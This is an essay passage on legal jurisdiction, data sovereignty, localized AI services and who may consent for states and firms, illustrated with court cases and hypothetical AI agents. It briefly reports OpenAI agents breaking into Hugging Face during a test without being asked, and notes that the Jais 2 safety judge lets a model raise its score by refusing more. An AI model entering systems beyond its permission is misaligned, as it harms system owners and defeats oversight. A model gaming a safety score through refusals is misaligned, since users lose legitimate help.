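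### Cuban pajamas in Canada

Sometimes a company cannot satisfy two countries' laws by following the stricter one. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary stopped selling Cuban-made pajamas because the American embargo on Cuba covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies. But a Canadian order barred Canadian companies from obeying the embargo. The order was made under a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to comply with certain foreign laws. The subsidiary put the pajamas back on sale after Canada began an investigation.

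Suppose an AI had managed the stock. Doing nothing would have left the pajamas on sale and broken American law. Removing them because of the embargo would have broken Canadian law. The AI would have needed a rule for breaking the tie:

| Rule | Whose law wins | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the place where the act happens | Canada's | Some acts, such as moving data, have no single place |
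| Follow the owner's home state | The United States' | Companies would carry their home law everywhere |
| Avoid the larger penalty | That of whichever state fines more | States would have a reason to raise their fines |
| Weigh both states' interests | Probably Canada's | Results are hard to predict, and courts tend to favor their own state |
| Ask for an exemption | That of whichever state doesn't give way | The AI still has to do something while it waits |

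For a shop in Canada, the best default is to follow the law of the place where the act happens, because Canadians make that law and can change it. The agent should also tell its managers that the laws conflict and ask them to seek an exemption.

A company could also evade Canada's order by inventing a business reason, because the order did not stop a store from dropping pajamas that sold badly. In 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice made such excuses harder to use under the EU's own blocking statute. A German phone company had canceled an Iranian bank's contracts without explanation. The court held that if the evidence suggested American sanctions were the reason, the company had to prove otherwise. An AI that must be honest could not use such an excuse anyway.

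### Two valid laws on one street

In the pajama case each state had its own territory, but in much of the world two or more legal orders share the same ground. In *What is Legal Pluralism?* (1986), the legal scholar John Griffiths distinguished two forms. In the weak form, a state allows different rules for different groups, as when it lets religious courts handle marriages. In the strong form, people live under several orders, whether or not the state approves. For example, a fishing village may have rules about who casts nets where, and enforce them by refusing to help anyone who breaks them, even if no statute mentions the village.

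In *Legal Pluralism* (1988), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry warned that if every social rule counts as law, the word soon covers all of social life. She also described how state and customary law reshape each other. Much of the "customary law" that colonial courts applied in Africa took shape under colonial rule. An AI that learned a village's law from a colonial handbook might therefore enforce rules the villagers had never lived by.

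*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) shows how two legal orders can both be valid. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a citizen of the Seminole Nation, of sex crimes committed on land that treaties had reserved for the Creek Nation in the 1830s. The state had prosecuted such cases for over a century, as if the reservation no longer existed. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the reservation. Oklahoma therefore had no power to try McGirt, and a federal court later convicted him.

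The Creek reservation includes most of Tulsa. If a Creek citizen robs a shop there, federal and tribal courts can try the case but Oklahoma's cannot. If neither the robber nor the victim is Native American, Oklahoma prosecutes. If only the victim is Native American, either Oklahoma or the federal government can prosecute, under a 2022 ruling. These rules don't affect who owns the shop.

In Griffiths's terms this is weak pluralism, because a federal court decided that the reservation still existed. But the Creek Nation had kept its own government while Oklahoma ignored the reservation's boundary. Before 2020, an AI that deferred to whoever had effective control would have sided with Oklahoma and been wrong about the law.

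A map showing one authority for each place can't represent Tulsa, where jurisdiction over a crime depends on who did what to whom as well as where. An AI agent working for the police there often couldn't know all this in time, since a dispatcher rarely learns a suspect's tribal citizenship before sending a car. Tribal and local governments in Oklahoma have agreed to let each other's officers make arrests and to leave prosecutors to work out afterwards which court should hear the case.

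## National control over data, online platforms and AI services

An email may be sent from Kenya, stored on a server in Ireland and belong to a customer of an American company. Countries disagree about how much authority each of them has over such data, and even about whether entering another country's computers breaks international law.

### Sovereignty online

China claims the most authority. Its government declared in a 2010 white paper that the internet on Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty. In 2015 Xi Jinping told a conference in Wuzhen that countries should respect one another's right to choose how to develop and regulate the internet. The state controls which foreign sites residents can reach and holds platforms responsible for what users post.

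In 2022 the United States and about 60 partners backed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which calls for one global network on which information flows freely. They object to governments that cut their people off from the rest of the network, but they accept that laws apply online, since they all prosecute online fraud. China's position still appeals to governments without large platforms of their own, because otherwise companies in California write many of the rules their citizens must follow online.

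The filters around China's network, often called the Great Firewall, pose a problem for boundary proponents. They fit Critch's definition of a membrane better than most land borders do, because they inspect what passes and officials work constantly to maintain them. An AI that policed membranes would help to block the VPNs that people in China use to read foreign newspapers. Putting persons first, as Dalrymple does, gives the opposite result, because both the reader and the publisher want the article to get through.

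States also disagree about hacking by governments. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, treats sovereignty as a binding rule for cyber operations. The experts agreed that a state breaks this rule by physically damaging equipment in another country or by interfering with government functions such as elections. They could not agree on whether operations with lesser effects also break it.

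In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied that international law has a specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty through cyber operations. He considered sovereignty a general principle and said that a hacking state may instead break the rule against coercive intervention. France's defense ministry took nearly the opposite position in 2019, saying that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by another state could violate French sovereignty. The African Union's 2024 common position is at least as strict as France's, and the European Union's members declared later that year that cyber operations can violate sovereignty.

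Suppose an AI agent working for a British agency copies patient files from a hospital server in Lyon and damages nothing. On the French view, it may have violated France's sovereignty. On the British view it hasn't, and it hasn't intervened unlawfully either, because copying files coerces nobody. Either way, the copying is probably a crime under French law. The stricter French view suits an AI better because it mostly requires the AI to check whether it has permission to enter, while the British view would let it go through every hospital network in Europe as long as it coerced no one.

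### Where data sits, where it may go and who can demand it

"Data sovereignty" can refer to several kinds of rules. A data localization law makes companies keep data in the country, while a transfer restriction lets data leave only on certain conditions. Neither necessarily prevents a foreign government from ordering a company to hand over data stored in the country.

According to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a French decree of March 2026 requires companies that host health data to store it in the European Economic Area. They may send it elsewhere, or let someone elsewhere view it remotely, if they meet the conditions in EU law. Their contracts must list any non-European laws that could force them to give access, and they must publish a map of transfers and of the risk of unauthorized foreign access.

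### One patient's record

Suppose a woman has a heart operation in a hospital in Lyon. A record of her stay goes into France's national health data system. The Health Data Hub, the public body that gives researchers access to the system, then extracts some of its data for a European Medicines Agency study of how common various diseases are. A code replaces her name. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary hosts the extract in data centers in France.

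The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the record throughout. Keeping the record in France involves no transfer. Sending it to a laboratory in Boston would require a legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the United States protects personal data adequately, or a contract with approved privacy clauses.

The European Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions, after complaints by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. *Schrems I* (2015) ended an arrangement called Safe Harbor, and *Schrems II* (2020) ended its successor, Privacy Shield. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that American surveillance practices didn't meet EU standards for privacy and redress. *Schrems II* kept the contracts valid, but anyone who relies on one must now check whether the law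 in the destination country would override its protections.

An American court can still ask for the record while it is in France. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the point in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is located (text on govinfo). The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that the Act only clarified existing law and that other countries follow the same principle.

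Under Article 48 of the GDPR, by contrast, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, as quoted in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). But an American court can send its order to Microsoft in Washington State, which can ask its Irish subsidiary for the file. According to 2B Advice's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the guidelines, a request from a parent company falls under the general transfer rules rather than Article 48. The subsidiary would still need a legal basis to send the file.

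France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, considered this arrangement in *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres* (2026). Privacy groups and a doctors' union asked the court to cancel the permission for the drug agency's studies. The judges accepted that they could not rule out American requests for the data through Microsoft's parent company. They upheld the permission anyway, because the records are coded, the raw extracts are kept only for a limited time, the hub checks each export for the risk that someone could identify a patient, and the permission lasts only three years. Data about who logs in to the platform may go to Microsoft administrators in the United States, but it contains no health information.

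The court treated the risk as something to reduce rather than a reason to forbid the arrangement. That is sensible for a coded extract, though patients must still rely on Microsoft to resist an order for their data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, although he said this had never happened.

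Encryption would protect her better if the hub alone held the keys, since Microsoft could not then hand over readable data. But researchers have to decrypt the data to analyze it, and they do this on Microsoft's machines.

*Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) recounts that the French government promised in 2020 to move the country's health data hub off Microsoft but did not. A law of May 2024 required sovereign hosting, but the decree needed to implement it was still missing more than a year after the deadline. In April 2026 the hub, now called Plateforme des données de santé (2026), chose the French company Scaleway as its new host after a selection process with more than 350 technical requirements. It expects to manage its own copy of the main national database by early 2027.

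The patient's record will stay in France after the move, but an American court will no longer be able to reach it through the host's parent company. No localization law would have achieved this. An AI agent that handles her record therefore needs to know not only where the server is, but also which company controls it and whose orders that company must obey.

### Transfer rules in late 2026

Since 2023, a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, has let European organizations send personal data to American companies that publicly commit to its rules. More than 3,700 companies had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged the framework in the EU's General Court and lost in September 2025. His appeal is pending.

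In June 2026 the US Supreme Court created a newer threat to the EU-US data transfer framework by upholding President Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause. The commission enforces the companies' promises, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's organization, noyb, counts 259 references to the commission in the European decision that approved the framework. Noyb also objects that the body that hears complaints about surveillance is part of the US executive branch and depends on an order that the president can change.

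Officials on both sides told Duball's audience of privacy professionals that the ruling made no practical difference. A Commission official argued that it mainly concerned the commercial part of the framework, not government access. That is true of the ruling, but the two earlier arrangements failed because of government access. Until March 2027, Section 702 of the surveillance law still allows American officials to compel technology providers to help with foreign intelligence, as Rijo (2026) notes in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

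Other large countries restrict transfers in different ways. Suppose a hospital wants to send the named medical records of 20,000 local patients abroad:

| Where the hospital is | What its transfer rules require |
|---|---|
| European Union | An approved destination, approved contract clauses or another basis in the GDPR |
| China | A security assessment by the internet regulator, because the records are sensitive and cover at least 10,000 people |
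| India | Nothing special under the 2023 data protection act unless the government restricts the destination or tells large data holders to keep certain data at home; most duties start in 2027 |
| United States | No general federal permit, but a 2025 Justice Department rule bars or limits access to such data from China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries |

India is stricter about payment data, which a 2018 order from its central bank requires companies to store only in India. China also forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official permission. The American rule is a change in policy, since the United States pressed for free data flows in trade talks for years before dropping that demand at the World Trade Organization in 2023.

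States can reduce these conflicts by agreement. *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that the Act lets approved foreign governments seek data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases, if they do not target Americans and their laws protect privacy. Britain and Australia have such agreements with the United States. An AI agent that receives a foreign order should check for an agreement before it concludes that the two countries' laws conflict.

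### What localization costs and protects

Most estimates of the cost come from models. In 2014 Matthias Bauer and colleagues estimated that enacted or proposed data laws would reduce GDP by 0.1% in India and 1.7% in Vietnam. A 2015 study by the Leviathan Security Group compared cloud prices and found that companies in some countries would pay 30 to 60% more if they had to buy computing at home. Martina Ferracane and Erik van der Marel used trade data instead. They estimated that countries would import about 5% more services on average if they lifted their limits on moving data across borders.

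The trade estimate is closer to a measurement than the others, but countries that restrict data often restrict trade in other ways, so the effects are hard to separate. Cloud prices have also changed a lot since 2015. The cost probably matters most in small countries, where few providers would build a data center just for the local market.

How data localization affects security depends on the threat. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo argued in a 2022 paper that strict localization would interfere with 13 of the 14 groups of measures in a widely used security standard, partly because companies could not combine evidence of attacks from different countries. They reached this conclusion by analyzing the rules rather than counting breaches.

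Ukrainian law required government data to stay in the country until February 2022, when parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Officials copied important registers to servers abroad. Russian missiles hit a government data center early in the war.

Defenders of localization reply that storing data abroad is also risky, because a foreign government could order a provider to cut off a hospital or ministry. The economic models leave out that risk. Ngo makes the same complaint about free trade, that independence is harder to price than efficiency. This is a good argument for keeping a usable copy at home, but it doesn't justify forbidding a second copy abroad. Such a ban would have left Ukraine more exposed.

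Localization also makes data easier for the local government to seize. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a state-owned company's data centers in China and stored the encryption keys there. Keeping records in the country mostly protects a patient in Lyon from foreign officials, but it leaves a human rights lawyer in Beijing more exposed to the Chinese government.

### How a service decides where its user is

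An AI service that adapts to local law has to know which country its user is in. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could work this out from live location data, account details and contracts, and then look up the applicable rules in an up-to-date database.

To locate a user, most websites start with the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Companies maintain lists that match these numbers to places. The lists are much more accurate for countries than for streets. For years, when one of these companies, MaxMind, knew only that an address was somewhere in the United States, it listed a point near the center of the country. Millions of addresses were matched to that point, which was on a farm in Kansas, and police officers, tax agents and angry strangers turned up there looking for thieves and missing people.

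If a list matching IP addresses to countries were right for 99.5% of users, a service with 100 million users would still place half a million in the wrong country. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be wherever its server is. A roaming phone often sends its traffic through its home network, so a Turkish journalist visiting Berlin may appear to be in Istanbul. An AI that relied on the IP address might then apply Turkey's law against insulting the president to a conversation in Germany.

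Courts have accepted imperfect methods of identifying a country's users since *LICRA v. Yahoo!* (2000). Two French anti-racism groups sued because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site, which French criminal law forbade. Yahoo said it couldn't tell which users were French. Three experts estimated that it could identify about 70% of French users from their IP addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked users to state their nationality. The Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French users' access to the memorabilia or pay 100,000 francs a day.

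Yahoo soon removed most such items for all users, but denied that the order was the reason. It also asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable. It won at first, but in 2006 an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question.

*Google v. CNIL* (2019) concerned the reverse problem, in which a national authority wanted a rule applied worldwide. The EU lets people ask search engines to remove certain links from results for their names. Google removed such links only from the European versions of its search engine, and France's data protection authority fined it €100,000. The European Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal only across the EU, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people there from reaching the links another way. But it said EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing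 privacy against access to information.

In 2024, Australia's online safety regulator wanted X to hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere, because Australians could get around a local block with a VPN. A judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, partly because it would have overridden other countries' decisions about what their own residents may see.

Blocking content only in the countries that ban it is a good default for an AI as well, because one country's ban on jokes about its king shouldn't apply everywhere. Some users will get around local blocks, but a service that takes reasonable steps to locate its users is only trying to avoid breaking local law itself. An AI that tried to unmask every VPN user would be enforcing that law on the country's behalf. Worldwide removal makes more sense for material that nearly every country bans, such as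 images of child sexual abuse.

Maps are a less visible form of local adaptation. Google Maps has shown Kashmir's outer border as a solid line to users in India, where publishing a map that contradicts the official one is a crime, and as a dotted line elsewhere. Since February 2025 it has labeled the Gulf of Mexico "Gulf of America" for users in the United States, kept the old name for users in Mexico and shown both to everyone else. Nothing on the map indicates that people across the border see a different one.

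### Where AI companies sell and what they change

AI developers set some national restrictions themselves. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and warns that it may suspend accounts used elsewhere. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by treating control as more important than location, as France's health data platform did. It barred companies more than half owned by businesses from unsupported regions such as China, even if those companies operate in a permitted country.

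Other governments want AI systems hosted in their own countries. OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's program for governments, offers local data centers that help them meet data sovereignty laws, and versions of ChatGPT customized for services such as health care and education, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI for Countries Offers 'A Clear Alternative to Authoritarian Versions of AI'*. OpenAI says that some advanced models may be too risky for some environments, and that it evaluates the risks before each deployment of a new model.

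Under the CLOUD Act, American courts could order OpenAI to hand over a ministry's conversations even if they were stored in a local data center, provided OpenAI controlled them. The act applies in the same way to Microsoft's servers in France. If a local company ran the model and OpenAI had no access to the data, such an order would probably yield no conversations.

When OpenAI launched the program in May 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called the extent of customization one of the big questions. OpenAI gave a partial answer in February 2026 with *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, which accompanied a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The document allows localization to change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must state in each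 affected response what type of information is missing and why. It must also mark anything added.

Some limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, so an interior ministry couldn't order a version that lists dissidents. However, the promises about facts and notices cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and don't clearly cover an app that a government builds on the same model.

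The United Arab Emirates may soon be a harder test of the rules than Estonia. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing the news site Semafor, reports that OpenAI is working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the country, with content restrictions that match Emirati law and values. Under OpenAI's policy, that version could omit criticism of the ruling families if the law required it, but it would have to tell users about the omission.

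### An Arabic model's instructions on sovereignty

Developers sometimes write such rules themselves. *Jais 2* (2026), a technical report by the Jais Team, describes Arabic-focused models developed by a university in Abu Dhabi and two companies. The team generated about 116,000 questions and answers to teach the models safe behavior, about 66,000 of them on regional topics.

The instructions for generating these answers called for balance and peaceful solutions in sovereignty disputes, and for a fair account of "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". They required a refusal if an answer couldn't safely and accurately meet the guidelines. Much of this guidance would suit any careful model.

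The scoring is less balanced. For regional issues, one of the evaluators' criteria is whether a response confirms "the country's narrative" and affirms its sovereign rights and historical claims. Egypt and Sudan both claim the Hala'ib Triangle on the Red Sea, so no answer could confirm both narratives, and a neutral answer could lose marks with each. Another criterion is that answers be unbiased, so a model has conflicting targets.

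The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, also differs by language. Only the Arabic version includes an instruction to answer political and cultural questions briefly and generally, without naming any parties or viewpoints. If the model followed it, someone who asked about Hala'ib in Arabic might not even learn which countries claim it.

An AI judge rated more of the larger model's answers safe when the model was given a safety prompt. The share rose from about 89% to 99% on questions written from a government's perspective, and from 93% to almost 100% on questions from an opposition perspective. This doesn't show that the answers became fairer, because the first question on the judge's list accepts either a refusal or an unbiased answer, so a model can improve its score by refusing more often.

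### Adapting to local law or helping to censor

Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany under a law that elected legislators passed and can repeal. An American company that ignored that law would be replacing Germans' decision with its own. Democratic legitimacy is the best argument for adapting to local law, though it doesn't apply in countries ruled by dictators.

Companies that operate in such countries also argue that people are better off with a filtered service than with none. Google opened a censored search engine in China in 2006 and told users when it had removed results. It pulled out in 2010 after hackers attacked its systems and tried to get into activists' email accounts. In an authoritarian country today, the alternative to a foreign AI that avoids some topics may be a domestic one that repeats the official line. A student who needs help with chemistry would lose a lot if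 the foreign one were withdrawn.

Critics can reply that a chatbot is a more effective censor than a search engine. A curious user may notice that a newspaper is missing from a list of search results, but a chatbot writes a smooth answer that shows no gap. OpenAI's notices would help, but only when someone asks about the forbidden subject. A teenager who has never heard of a massacre won't ask about it, and a general history of the country may be her only chance to learn of it. The notice therefore has to appear there as well.

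The reply is convincing about hidden omissions and false statements, but less so about open refusals. An AI that tells a user in Cairo that local law prevents it from discussing a subject is withholding help, but it isn't deceiving her. It would deceive her if it said that Hala'ib is undisputedly Egyptian. The AI should not state as fact something it has good reason to think false, even if a government wants it to. Under India's map law, an AI could say that it is showing the official Indian border, an explanation that a plain map lacks.

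It is harder to say which omissions are acceptable. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights allows limits on speech only if they are set out in law and necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. A ban on peaceful criticism of a president fails that test. Even the German example may not pass. In 1996 the UN's Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of a man who denied that the Nazi gas chambers existed, but in 2011 it said that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant.

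A developer can follow the covenant where its answer is clear and disclose what it omits where the answer is unclear. This approach fails if a government also forbids the disclosure. The developer would then have to either mislead its users or leave the country, and leaving is much harder for a company that has just built a data center there.

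## Who may consent for a state or a firm

An AI that crosses boundaries only with consent needs to know who can consent for a state or a firm. A foreign company that wants to build a data center can't ask a whole country for consent the way a surgeon asks a patient. It has to ask an official, who may have no right to agree, and millions of citizens may dislike the answer. Firms have the same two problems on a smaller scale.

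### Signing for a state

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) treats heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as able to bind their states because of their office. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state names its representative and says what that person may sign. If somebody signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

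A president may sign a treaty without the parliamentary approval that the constitution requires. Under article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the state is usually still bound. It can claim that its consent was invalid only if the breach of the constitution was manifest, meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith, and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

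In the Bakassi case, Nigeria argued that it was not bound by a 1975 declaration extending its sea boundary with Cameroon. Its head of state, Yakubu Gowon, had signed the declaration with Cameroon's president, but Nigeria said its constitution had also required the approval of its Supreme Military Council. The International Court of Justice agreed that such rules are fundamental. But it held that the breach was not manifest, because Nigeria had not properly publicized the limit and Cameroon had no duty to keep up with Nigerian law.

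Article 46 makes treaties dependable, but it can bind citizens to a treaty their leader had no power to make. The rule seems fair partly because diplomats can't know every foreign constitution. An AI can read them all, so a breach that Cameroon's officials could have missed in 1975 might be obvious to it. An AI helping a government negotiate should ask whether the other side's parliament has approved the treaty, even where the law would let that government rely on the other president's signature.

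### Rival governments and absent presidents

These rules work only when it is clear who the president is. When that is disputed, the traditional test is effective control of the country. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled until 1919. His successors canceled his government's contracts. In 1923 an arbitrator, the US chief justice William Howard Taft, ruled that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had really governed the country, even though Britain had never recognized it. But Taft rejected a bank's claim for money it had paid out in the regime's last days, because the bank knew that Tinoco wanted the money for his own use abroad.

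The rival test of who may consent for a state is democratic legitimacy. After Haiti's army overthrew its elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, the generals ran the country for three years. The United Nations still treated Aristide as president, and in 1994 the Security Council authorized force to restore him.

Effective control is easier to check than democratic legitimacy, but if control is enough to consent for a state, whoever wins a coup can sign away the country's oil. Requiring democratic legitimacy prevents that, but states apply this requirement inconsistently and deal every day with many governments that have never won a fair election.

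The choice of test matters most when a government invites foreign troops, because its consent makes their presence lawful. The troops must keep to the terms of the invitation and leave if the government withdraws it.

In Libya in 2019, rival authorities met different tests. The Tripoli government, formed under a UN-brokered agreement, had UN recognition but controlled little of the country. A parliament elected in 2014 sat in the east and backed the commander Khalifa Haftar, who held most of the territory and was attacking Tripoli. That November, the Tripoli government signed security and maritime agreements with Turkey, then asked for military help. The parliament objected that such agreements needed its approval. Turkey sent forces anyway, and Haftar's offensive had collapsed by June 2020.

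Turkey relied on recognition to decide who could consent for Libya. A test of effective control would have favored Haftar, and the last election would have favored the parliament, though its term had run out. Even a valid invitation might not have been enough, since the Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on Libya that no Libyan government could waive.

President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi of Yemen had lost control more completely. Houthi rebels took the capital in 2014. Hadi resigned under pressure in January 2015, escaped to Aden, withdrew his resignation and asked neighboring states to intervene. Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing in late March, as he was fleeing the country. Critics said that a president with almost no control, whose term had arguably ended, couldn't consent to the bombing of Yemen. Defenders replied that if this were so, rebels could cancel a government's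 right to ask for help just by capturing its capital. The Security Council affirmed Hadi's legitimacy that April but did not expressly authorize the bombing.

Viktor Yanukovych had much less success than Hadi. He fled Kyiv in February 2014, and Russia soon produced a letter in which he asked it to send troops. Ukraine's parliament had voted to remove him, and under the constitution only parliament could admit foreign troops. Most states disregarded the letter. Both presidents had lost control, but the main difference was that other states still recognized Hadi.

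Diplomatic recognition is a poor measure of what a country's people want, and an AI should rely on it less as the stakes rise. It could reasonably accept the word of a recognized government in exile about where to deliver food. It should require much better evidence of what the people want before helping to plan air strikes on the cities that government has fled.

### Signing for a company

An employee has actual authority to do what the company has told her she may do, including whatever her job normally requires. She has apparent authority if the company leads outsiders to think she may act for it and they reasonably rely on this.

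In a 1964 English case, a man named Kapoor hired architects for a property company. The board had never appointed him managing director but had let him act as one, so the Court of Appeal made the company pay the architects. Kapoor could not have given himself this authority by printing a business card. Likewise, an AI agent shouldn't treat an email as authorized by the company just because the sender signs it "chief financial officer".

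Owning a company doesn't entitle someone to give orders on its behalf either. In 1906, shareholders with about 55% of the votes told an English company's directors to sell its business. The directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused. The Court of Appeal supported them, because the company's constitution left management to the board unless shareholders overruled it by a three-quarters vote. Employees usually have no vote, although in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, they elect half of the supervisory board.

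Acts beyond a company's powers used to be void, whoever had agreed to them. In 1875 the House of Lords refused to enforce a railway-carriage maker's contract to finance a railway in Belgium, because the company's founding document did not allow it. The judges held that even a unanimous shareholder vote couldn't have made the contract valid. This rule hurt contractors who hadn't read the document. British law now generally lets an outsider who deals in good faith rely on the board, much as article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a foreign state rely on a president.

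In 1991 the House of Lords held that a London council had no power to speculate on interest rates, so the contracts it had made with banks to do so were void. An AI dealing with a public body therefore has to check that body's legal powers more carefully than it would check a manufacturer's.

### A password and a customer database

Suppose a sales manager at the washing machine factory logs in with her own password on a Friday evening and tells the company's AI agent to copy the whole customer database to a storage account outside the company. Her password is good evidence of who she is, but it doesn't show that the company wants her to take 40,000 customers' records.

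An employee who asks her company's AI agent to export customer data can't rely on apparent authority, because it protects outsiders who have to go by appearances. The agent works for the company and can look up its rules. Exporting her own 50 accounts for a trade fair is probably part of her job, but sending all the customer data to a private account probably isn't. If the rules don't cover the request, the agent should directly ask whoever is responsible for that data instead of trusting an approval that she forwards. Meanwhile, it can offer to export her own accounts.

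A shareholder's approval would not be enough. The board could approve the copying on the company's behalf, but it can't waive the customers' rights under privacy law.

American hacking law is looser. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had searched a license plate database for money. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to exceed their authorized access to a computer. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the sergeant hadn't done so, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court treated access as something a person either has or lacks.

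If the sales manager is allowed to open every customer record, copying the records probably wouldn't be federal hacking, though it might be theft of trade secrets and a breach of her contract. An agent that treated the hacking law as the company's only boundary would therefore hand over the database.

### Whether a user's permission is enough

Many agents act for someone who has a password to a system but doesn't own the system. A start-up called Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place. Users gave it permission to use their Facebook accounts, and it sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its connection, but Power got around the block.

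In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission might have been enough at first but was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. The judges imagined a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. He has the friend's permission to open the box, but he also needs the bank's permission to come in. The example is a little slanted, since any bank would throw out a man with a shotgun, while Power had only ignored Facebook's cease-and-desist letter and its attempt to block access.

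Amazon made a similar argument in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon called this trespass and said that using code instead of a lockpick did not make it lawful. In March 2026, a district judge agreed that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stay out of the accounts while the case continued.

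The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4 because Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer was the one entering Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Power's own systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

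The ruling leaves mostly open whose permission an agent needs. According to the law firm Cooley's alert *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result might change if an AI company's servers contacted the website directly or if the company had more control over the agent. The court also left Amazon free to sue under other laws and to regulate its customers through its terms of service.

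Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that Perplexity, not the customer, had chosen to enter the store. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed a new complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

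Perplexity mainly argues that customers have a right to an assistant. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, the company said Amazon doesn't believe in "your right to hire labor". A customer could click the same buttons herself, and the account and the money are hers. The judges also worried that under Amazon's theory, ordinary shoppers who used an agent might be committing a crime.

Amazon replies that agents should work openly and let a business decide whether to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that website owners need the power to keep out attackers but will claim more power than they need. If every site could make its preferences legally binding, he says, people would have to check whether they had permission before each visit.

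An Amazon customer who shops through an AI agent is somewhere between a tenant and a shopper in a store. A tenant can usually invite a guest whom the landlord dislikes, but a shopper can't let a friend into the store after closing time. So it is hard to say whether Amazon should be able to refuse the agent, especially as Amazon has its own reasons to want customers looking at its pages. It is clearer that the agent shouldn't disguise itself. If it identifies itself and Amazon turns it away, the customer can shop elsewhere or complain to a regulator. Pretending to be a person would settle the dispute in her favor without Amazon's knowledge.

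An AI's designers also have less reason than a court to care which computer sends the request. OpenAI's revised rules prohibit its models from getting around a restriction by acting indirectly. A model that followed them could not disregard a refusal just because its instructions passed through the customer's laptop.

### Agents that entered without permission

Amazon and Perplexity at least agree that a customer asked for the shopping. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

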